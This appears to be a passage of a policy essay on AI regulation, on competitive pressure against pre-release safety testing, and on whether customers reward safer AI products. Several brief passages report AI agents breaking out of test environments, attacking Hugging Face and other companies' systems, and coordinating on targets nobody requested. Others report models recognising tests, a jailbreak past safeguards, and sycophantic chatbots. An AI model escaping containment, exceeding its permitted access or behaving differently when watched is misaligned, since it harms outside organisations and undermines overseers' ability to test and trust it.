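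Because of this attachment, waiting can do harm even when a company can change its software overnight. If a companion has spent two years encouraging someone to depend on it, making it more distant may hurt that person. A duty that applies from the start of the relationship avoids this problem. The case for early duties is therefore strongest for design features that create attachment, such as messages that discourage a user from leaving.

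### Duties that a legislature can correct

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests two ways out of the dilemma. Governments can keep regulation flexible, or try to predict early how people might respond to a technology and to different rules. The two work well together, because a flexible rule does less damage when a prediction is wrong. As Eguiluz and colleagues note, Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. He favoured rules that adapt to new evidence.

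California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Nobody knows whether three hours is the right interval, or whether the reminders help at all. A review date would require legislators to look at the evidence, say after three years, and then keep, change or drop the rule. The review works only if companies have kept records since the first sale. It also creates uncertainty, and a company may put off an expensive redesign if it expects the rule to be dropped.

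A legislature can also set an outcome and let companies choose how to reach it. For example, a chatbot might have to respond safely in 99 out of 100 staged conversations with a user in crisis. A regulator could raise or lower the figure as it learned more, and a company with a better method could use it right away. But developers might train their chatbots to pass the test without making them safer in real conversations, so the regulator would have to keep changing the staged ones. Parson recommends giving expert agencies more power to tighten or loosen rules in this way, but admits that this takes some decisions away from elected politicians.

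Lawsuits are slow and uncertain, but liability does not require a new statute for each product. The judge in the Florida case let a claim about a companion chatbot proceed without needing a law specific to such chatbots.

An early immunity is much harder to correct than an early liability rule, because the companies it protects will fight to keep it. Any safe harbour for AI developers or federal bar on state AI laws should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The House draft limits its bar to three years, so that bar would be easier to correct than Section 230, which has no expiry date.

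Croy's question about how much to spend on keeping a technology correctable has no general answer, but some measures are cheap. Keeping records costs little compared with redesigning a product that millions of people already use. Requiring developers to keep hosted products updatable also costs little, since most update them anyway.

The EU's exemption for high-risk systems already on the market makes those systems harder to correct than they need to be. Applying the American car standards only to new vehicles made sense because replacing the steering column in millions of old ones would have been extremely expensive. A company that hosts its own hiring software, however, can update it for every customer at once. But a significant design change ends the system's exemption from the new duties, so the company has a reason not to make one.

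## Whether one company can afford the time for pre-release safety work

Until a legislature adds a safety duty, each company decides how much testing, redesign and safeguarding to do before it releases a product. Managers who want to be careful may still fear that a rival will release first. This pressure is a strong reason to doubt that companies will do enough safety work voluntarily, and it helps explain why some now ask for rules that would bind every company.

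### Two companies and a three-month test

Suppose companies A and B are about to release similar AI agents. A full safety test takes three months and costs $10 million. If both companies release at the same time, each earns $100 million before the cost of testing and accidents. If only one tests, the other releases first and takes $20 million of its rival's profit. Testing an agent removes its 10 percent chance of causing a serious accident, which would frighten customers away from both companies and cost each $150 million.

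| | B tests | B releases untested |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns $90 million, B earns $90 million | A earns $55 million, B earns $105 million |
| **A releases untested** | A earns $105 million, B earns $55 million | A earns $70 million, B earns $70 million |

Companies A and B each earn $90 million in profit if both test and $70 million if neither does. If B tests, A earns $105 million by releasing untested. If B releases untested, A earns $70 million by doing the same and only $55 million by testing. A therefore earns $15 million more by skipping the test whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip it, and each earns $20 million less than if both had tested.

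Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made the general version of this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, when all three worked at OpenAI. They asked why drug companies, which also gain by selling early, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulators, courts and customers already penalize drug companies for their failures. The example shows how much outside pressure is needed to prevent such a race.

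Suppose an accident also does $300 million of harm to outsiders, and the companies currently pay for none of it. If the law made them pay for more than half, the expected cost of releasing an untested product would rise by more than $15 million, and testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

Customers could also reward testing by paying more for an agent that had visibly passed. If they would pay $20 million more in total, A would earn $75 million by testing while B did not, compared with $70 million if neither tested. But if both agents had passed, customers would have no reason to pay extra for either, so A would still earn more by skipping the test when B takes it. The likely outcome is that only one company tests its agent and earns less than the other.

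A large lead also makes testing easier to justify. If A is a year ahead, a three-month test does not let B overtake it, so A loses no sales by waiting. The test costs $10 million and avoids an expected loss of $15 million. Even if testing let B release first, it would still pay as long as releasing first was worth less than $5 million to A. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of being first may be small in AI, because companies that enter later can learn from the pioneer's mistakes.

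Finally, A and B could agree to test. Each would still gain $15 million by breaking the agreement, so it needs either a penalty for breaches or later releases on which both companies would benefit from keeping it. If one breach ends the agreement for good, the company that breaks it gains $15 million once and loses $20 million on every later release. That is a good reason to keep the agreement, provided that the rival finds out about breaches and there are more releases to come. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress weakens this incentive, since companies may come to believe that the next release will decide the race.

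They also list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: the companies trust each other, all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates, all of them lose a lot if nobody does, a company that cooperates alone loses little, and a company that cheats gains little. Outside inspectors can help with several of these, because a company that can check on its rival needs less trust and can react before losing many sales.

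The table leaves out what users lose by waiting. A race that hurts the companies can still benefit everyone else, as a price war does, so the argument for slowing it is strongest when an accident could greatly harm outsiders.

### How long companies test

AI companies rarely publish how long their tests take, so most figures come from staff and testers who talk to journalists. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. In April 2025 it gave testers only days to evaluate o3, according to *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report. People involved said the testing was less thorough and they lacked resources.

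Shorter tests are not necessarily worse. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. A company that releases several related models a year also does not have to repeat every test from scratch. The quality of testing also depends on what testers can access. OpenAI says it has given outside organisations early versions of its models, some without their usual safeguards, so that they could measure what the underlying model can do. Still, automated tests detect only what someone has thought to measure, and the testers complained that they had too little time.

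In the best-documented case of a company taking more time for safety work before a release, the extra time was less than a week. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei received a message in mid-February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Senior safety staff feared that without the right safeguards the model could help someone make biological weapons. At the time, Amodei was also closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion.

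According to the full article in Bloomberg Businessweek, Anthropic's testers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, where they shut themselves in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts. They offered to work through the night and finish in 72 hours, which would have kept the release on schedule. Amodei refused. "If you do that, you will not do a good job," he recalls telling them. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

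This account makes Amodei look good, and he is one of its main sources. But he also said that competition made the delay of a few days "painful". A company under that pressure is unlikely to volunteer for a three-month test that its rivals skip.

In early June this year, President Trump ordered a voluntary government review of powerful models before release. A draft gave reviewers 90 days, but the final order gives them 30, after industry figures including David Sacks objected, according to PPC Land. Fortune (2026) reported that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry. Because the review is voluntary, the pressure to race remains, since a company that submits its model has to wait while competitors that skip the review can release at once.

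Competitive pressure can also affect how carefully a company runs its tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints a New York Times investigation, reports that two OpenAI employees e-mailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Nobody can be sure that better monitoring would have stopped them, but the employees had identified the right weakness.

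Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, like OpenAI's, entered real companies' systems during tests this year. In its September assessment of four such incidents, Anthropic explained that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check the test environment. The UK AI Security Institute replayed one of its own tests and found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested, which makes it harder to predict how they would behave in real use.

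### What safeguards cost

Safeguards also cost a company money after release. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are programs that read conversations with Claude and block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that the classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to answer users, and that Claude refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. In January 2026, they reported that a new version added about 1 percent to computing and wrongly refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests.

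For a company that spends $1 billion a year on computing to answer its users, that improvement would cut the cost of the safeguard from $237 million to about $10 million. Out of ten million harmless requests, the company would wrongly refuse about 5,000 instead of 38,000.

Requests about weapons of mass destruction are relatively easy for such a filter to handle, because few honest customers need detailed help with nerve agents. Hacking is harder, because an engineer checking an employer's software for weaknesses may ask a model for the same help as a criminal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. A customer whose legitimate request triggers these safeguards loses part of the capability that made the model worth buying.

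Anthropic's figures show that engineers can reduce these costs without making the product less safe. Tests are harder to shorten, particularly those that track how people behave over weeks or months. For a leading AI company, the lost time is probably a more serious obstacle to pre-release safety work than the cost.

### When a company holds a model back

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and kept it private. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei says the company worried about setting off an arms race and the decision was "very commercially expensive". The race began anyway when ChatGPT came out that November. Anthropic released Claude to the public the following March, when ChatGPT was already far better known. Nobody can measure how much the delay cost, since Claude might not have become as popular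 as ChatGPT even if released first. But the outcome roughly matches the prediction in the table for a company that waits alone.

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations says the model can find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks believed to be highly secure. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, after a delay of about two months.

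Anthropic could wait partly because it was ahead. In a June review of the public evidence, the research organisation Epoch AI judged that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. With that lead, a company can wait two months without much risk that a rival will release an equally good model. Anthropic could also keep working with the organisations that already had access. A company level with its rivals would have found the decision much harder.

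Soon after the general release began, the Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #173* that Anthropic had to shut both models down. Officials blamed a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which they had learned about from Amazon. They complained that Anthropic's Amodei had not taken the jailbreak seriously enough, but Amodei saw no need to withdraw the model.

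The shutdown was temporary, and a later version of Fable is now on general release. But a company weighing two more months of testing against two more months of sales should account for the chance that a government will withdraw the product. That risk is a reason to be careful, though a weak one if officials act unpredictably.

OpenAI also held back, but only after an accident. It paused the training of its most advanced models in September and said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). A spokesman said the company had slowed some of its research and needed to improve its safety work faster (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). By then one of its models had broken into another company's systems, and regulators and journalists were watching OpenAI closely. Its restraint is evidence that a visible failure can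 lead a company to slow down, but not strong evidence of what a company will do before one.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies have published policies that tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, assigned each model a safety level. A level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but nothing much more useful than a search engine would find. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use such a weapon. Until Anthropic had the stronger safeguards level 3 required, it would have to weaken a level 3 model, block some of its answers or not release it.

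An unconditional promise like this is expensive to keep if no other company makes it. In the example, a company earns $55 million if it tests and its rival does not, which is the worst result in the table. Companies have since made their promises more flexible.

OpenAI rewrote its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025 and may now adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the adjustment. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

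In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Its new policy separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

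Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She also said its policies had always concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the harm today's chatbots do, such as through ordinary errors. A company could pass every test for biological weapons without learning whether its chatbot makes some users ill.

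A conditional promise such as "we will test if you do" is reasonable because a company can keep it, whereas a company that would abandon an unconditional promise under pressure misleads everybody who relies on it. The condition also gives rivals a reason to behave well. But such promises can fail quickly, because one careless release frees every other company to relax. Anthropic's condition has a further weakness. When several companies are close together, each can sincerely believe that another is ahead, and then none of them has to slow down.

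### The dispute of September 2026

Many people inside the companies want somebody else to change these incentives. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026), but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

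Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must now improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly helped to build the next generation. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

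He argued that slowing down now to allow an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models show problems such as deception and loss of control. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about these problems.

His plan had three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside specialists would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. They would check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
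- **Coordination among companies in democracies.** They would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, he wanted the government to mediate these talks or give narrow permission for them.
- **Coordination between countries.** The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify them.

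Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. He wrote that they should stop pretending the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. According to Constantin, Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, which evaluates AI models and which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator.

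Sacks has a good case on antitrust, because competitors who agree to release fewer products can also keep prices high and hold back smaller rivals, and they will describe this as caution. Anthropic didn't need an antitrust waiver to restrict Mythos or to invite evaluators in. Sacks also has a point about approval. If it gave AI companies the immunity it gives makers of fully reviewed medical devices, they would have less reason to look for dangers the regulator had missed.

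His doubt about METR is stronger than it may look. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors answer to a public authority, whereas a company can ask evaluators it has invited to leave. The plan reduces this problem by leaving evaluators free to publish what they find, as Constantin notes, because a company that expelled them after a bad report would attract attention.

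Amodei's best answer to the rest is the table. A company that slowed down alone would earn $55 million while a rival earned $105 million. Anthropic and OpenAI also cannot make that decision for Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese laboratories. Product liability would change the result only if the companies expected to pay for much of the harm. That is doubtful for a large attack, which Amodei thinks could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Customers cannot put much pressure on a company either if they cannot see how carefully it has tested its agents.

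The charge of regulatory capture had come up again in August. Amodei answered that some people see all regulation as a gift to incumbents and others see it as protection for the public, but that the truth depends on what the rules contain. According to Fortune (2026), he said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies, including itself.

Much of this disagreement is about who should change the incentives. Competitors can already share some safety research and set some standards together without breaking antitrust law. Agreeing on how fast to improve their models is legally riskier because it limits what they will sell, but it would do the most to relieve race pressure. If Congress required every developer to complete the same tests, the companies would not need to agree on anything, and product liability could still apply. The EU already requires adversarial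 testing and incident reporting for the most advanced models. Congress has not imposed such a duty, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree.

The White House chose a voluntary agreement, a one-page accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) adds that it includes outside evaluators and refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

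The accord might help if the evaluators expose breaches, since companies are more likely to keep an agreement when they can see that their rivals are keeping it. But it sets no penalty for breaches and does not compensate a careful company for lost sales.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) reported that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies may let AI improve itself. He also defended what he calls a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a company's good practices. When people choose a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

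Competition for staff may counter race pressure, because every laboratory wants the same few researchers. But Amodei concedes that a company has the most influence on its rivals when it is in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before. That pace is consistent with wanting a slower race, because Anthropic loses ground if it slows down alone before the rules bind its rivals too.

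## How customers of AI products have responded to safety

A company that does safety work while its rivals move ahead can make up for the delay only if customers notice the extra care and prefer its product. Customers have had several chances to favor safer products since 2023, with mixed results. A case is good evidence of demand for safety only if buyers could see that one product was safer, nothing else explains their choice, and the effect lasted.

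### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) told Anthropic to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

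Customers reacted that weekend. US downloads of Claude rose 37 percent on Friday and another 51 percent on Saturday, according to Sensor Tower estimates reported by Lee (2026) in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Almost four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* reports that Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States and on Monday passed ChatGPT in US downloads across all phones. Anthropic said that more than a million people signed up each day that week (O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

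These changes look smaller next to ChatGPT's audience. If one user in 1,000 normally uninstalls the app on a given day, about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday. Lee estimates that ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, but were only 2 percent below the previous week. Much of the fall was therefore probably an ordinary weekend dip. Claude's daily users grew by about 27 percent in three days, but ChatGPT's app had 60 times as many users. If that ratio held in the United States, Claude's gain equaled about half a percent of ChatGPT's audience.

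QuitGPT, the group that organised the ChatGPT boycott, claimed more than 2.5 million participants. But FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that this includes people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott.

Claude was already becoming popular before the dispute. Earlier in February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads that mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's US App Store before the ads ran (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*) and first reached the top ten on 13 February (9to5Mac). ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market had fallen from 69.1 to 45.3 percent in the year to January (The Algorithmic Bridge, *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*).

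Some users had other reasons to leave ChatGPT. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* mentions a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting Trump. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reports that protesters also objected to immigration authorities using tools built on models like ChatGPT's.

Buyers rewarded Anthropic's public stand on how the military could use Claude, not a difference in how safe the two products were. OpenAI said its own contract contained the same core limits. The dispute did not make Claude less likely to invent facts or encourage a user's delusions. Amodei defended the limit on weapons by saying that today's most advanced AI systems, including Claude, were too unreliable for that use.

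*Pathways to AGI* (2026), a study of the leading AI companies, is more optimistic and treats the surge in downloads as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may be better aligned than critics had assumed. The surge shows that some people will change apps over a company's principles, but it is weak evidence that they would do so over a test result, which is harder to understand and rarely makes the news.

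### What remained of the surge

Claude kept its larger audience. Visits to its website rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, then stayed between 947 million and 969 million a month from May to August. The share of new users who were still visiting after six months rose from 25 to 45 percent. These are estimates by the web-traffic company Similarweb, reported in Rijo (2026), *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*.

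The dispute probably explains only part of this growth. Claude's share of traffic to AI websites rose from 6.0 to 8.9 percent in the month to 26 May, almost three months after the boycott began (PPC Land). Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* attributes Claude's gains to developers and other heavy users, who tend to stay once they have chosen a product. The dispute may have introduced many people to Claude, but they would have had little reason to stay unless it worked well.

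ChatGPT also kept growing, and by June it had a billion monthly app users (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). Its market share fell below half that month, but in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, Hale (2026) points to consumers choosing Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute.

People can also sign up for Claude without giving up ChatGPT. Users surveyed in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) commonly keep two or three AI assistants and choose between them by task. Of the 14 respondents who had made Claude their main assistant, 11 came from ChatGPT, though most people start with ChatGPT.

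A better test would compare people who joined Claude during the boycott with people who joined a few weeks earlier. If the first group stayed longer or paid more often, the company's principles might still have mattered to them after news coverage declined. Total visits cannot show this because they mix both groups with everyone who joined later.

The dispute also lost Anthropic business, because the limits that attracted some consumers were unacceptable to the Pentagon, one of the world's largest buyers. The lost contract was worth at most about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue for one recent quarter, but the Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Lockheed Martin said it would look to other providers, while Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic outside defence. A federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided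 appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers may delay or cancel purchases because of the dispute.

### Business customers

Anthropic's income depends less on the people who downloaded Claude that weekend than on its large customers. Sacra, which researches private companies, says the roughly 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September supplied 74 percent of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

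Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the same quarter (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, which exaggerates Anthropic's lead. Suppose a bank buys $100 worth of AI through a cloud company such as Amazon, which keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 in revenue and treats the $20 as a cost, whereas OpenAI would usually record only $80. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warns investors about this difference.

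Axios reported in October that OpenAI's sales came to about $50 billion a year, and that an earlier figure of $70 billion had counted sales through partners in full. If the same ratio held in the third quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion in sales would be $14 billion under Anthropic's method. Anthropic would still be ahead, but by much less.

Market-share figures also favour Anthropic. In September, 43.8 percent of the American businesses that use Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, paid for Anthropic's products and 40.6 percent paid for OpenAI's, according to the marketing agency SeoProfy (2026). Ramp's customers are not a representative sample of American companies. In an older survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, Anthropic had about a third of the business market and OpenAI a quarter. OpenAI disputes the survey's results.

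Anthropic's business customers have stayed, and those who were already buying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Most could have left, because 80 percent of revenue in the first half of the year depended on how much customers used the product, and many had made no long-term commitment (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

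It is much less clear that customers stayed because of safety. Anthropic had a reputation for caution for years before its revenue grew twelvefold in one year. The more recent change was in its products, especially Claude Code, a programming tool that reached $1 billion in yearly sales within six months of its launch. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on businesses.

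Kahn gives several examples of companies that chose Claude for what it could do. The design company Figma picked it for a product that writes code, but still uses OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some spreadsheet and presentation work because it performed better. The drug company Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 10 minutes. These companies may also have checked Claude's safety, but a company that mainly wanted the safest supplier would be less likely to use different models for different tasks.

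Price matters as well. An IBM executive told Kahn that the company's programming product needed Claude to be good enough but would have been too expensive if built on Claude alone. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. If customers were paying a large premium for safety, cheaper rivals would put less pressure on Anthropic's prices.

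Buyers rank safety higher when they say what decides a purchase. In 2024 Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 American managers who buy technology. The reasons companies gave for changing AI models included security and safety (46 percent), price (44 percent) and performance (42 percent). This survey, too, comes from an investor in Anthropic, and the differences are small. The "security and safety" category also combines companies' fear of leaking their customers' records with concern about harm to third parties.

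Business customers did not leave Anthropic in large numbers after it weakened its safety pledge in February 2026, or when it disclosed its models' break-ins between July and September. Its revenue grew 144 percent in the quarter after it weakened the pledge and another 47 percent in the quarter of the disclosures. Growth might have been faster without these events.

Customers may become more demanding as they give AI agents more responsibility. Franzen reports that Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it is unclear when an agent's actions could legally bind the organisation using it, or whether contractual limits on liability will hold up. The demand would come partly from liability law, because a company that might have to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to ask how the developer tested it.

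### Robotaxis

Passengers in a robotaxi have more at stake than most users of AI because an error can kill them. General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo competed in San Francisco in 2023, and the outcome seems to support the view that safety pays.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. When Cruise met California's regulators the next day, its staff did not tell them about the dragging. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, finding that Cruise's vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety.

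Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the United States. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report about the crash. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding.

The regulator withdrew Cruise's permits within about three weeks of the crash, so customers did not cause its collapse, and we do not know how many passengers would have kept riding. The collapse is much better evidence of what a company loses when a regulator stops trusting it than of how customers respond to safety. The concealment probably hurt Cruise more than the crash, which a human driver had started.

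Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 400,000 in early 2026. Over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, its cars had roughly 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, according to Waymo's own published comparison. A study with the insurer Swiss Re found a similar pattern, with Waymo's cars leading to 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers' cars over 25 million miles.

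The data are too limited to show much about deaths. At the national rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only one or two fatal crashes over the same distance, so a difference of one crash could be due to chance.

In spring 2025, passengers in San Francisco paid an average of $20.43 for a Waymo ride, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft, according to the price-comparison company Obi. Some of the extra 31 to 41 percent may have been for safety, since passengers can notice whether a car brakes smoothly or runs a red light. But they also get a private car with no driver to talk to or tip, and many tourists want to try one. Waymo also had less competition after Cruise left the market.

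Waymo's record with people outside its cars is a harder test of whether customers respond to safety. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its robotaxis had illegally passed stopped school buses. This could kill a child crossing the road, but a passenger in a hurry loses nothing by it. Waymo's ridership kept growing over the following months. Federal investigators and the school district in Austin, Texas, put pressure on the company, but there is no sign that passengers did.

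### When customers prefer less safe behaviour

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o because users could see the problem and complained. But many found the flattery irritating or useless, which is a different objection from fearing that it would harm someone, so the withdrawal doesn't clearly show that customers were demanding safety.

Four months later, users protested the opposite change. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it had trained to be less flattering, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes OpenAI's response as a series of apologies and a "strategic retreat". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

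In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive to be careful about mental health. He promised a version that would have more of what people had liked about GPT-4o and could act like a friend if the user wanted (*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026)). OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and its users protested again.

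Users who wanted GPT-4o back missed more than its agreeableness. The model had been part of ChatGPT for 641 days and the default for 451 of them, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). People had got used to its style and built their work around it. The version they wanted back was not the extremely agreeable one from April.

The protesters were a small minority too. OpenAI said in January 2026 that only 0.1 percent of its users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand because most users no longer had access to the model, but it suggests OpenAI could retire GPT-4o without losing much business. Companies may still listen to a small group if its members pay and complain loudly.

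In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of an AI's agreeableness separately from its familiarity. They compared how 1,604 people responded to agreeable and less agreeable AI when considering personal conflicts. In one part of the study, participants discussed a real conflict of their own. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace with the other person. Yet they rated the answers more highly, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

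The participants did not have to pay, and nobody tracked them over several months. Still, the findings are a serious problem for the idea that customers will push companies towards safer chatbots. The users could not recognise the harm because the flattery persuaded them that they were right. Some of the harm fell on the other person in the conflict, who had no say in the user's choice of chatbot.

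At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Those images show demand for a product without safeguards, although nobody knows how many people made them. The feature was free and built into a popular social network, so curious users could try it in seconds. In January X limited it to paying subscribers, which reduced use but meant that X was now selling access to a feature without the safeguard. Within a week, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and several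 other governments had begun investigating.

Grok's growth has since largely stalled, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). The scandal may have put some customers off, but Gemini and Claude were also improving and gaining users, so the stall is weak evidence that customers punished xAI. Any punishment came after millions of images already existed.

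### Experiments on what people would buy

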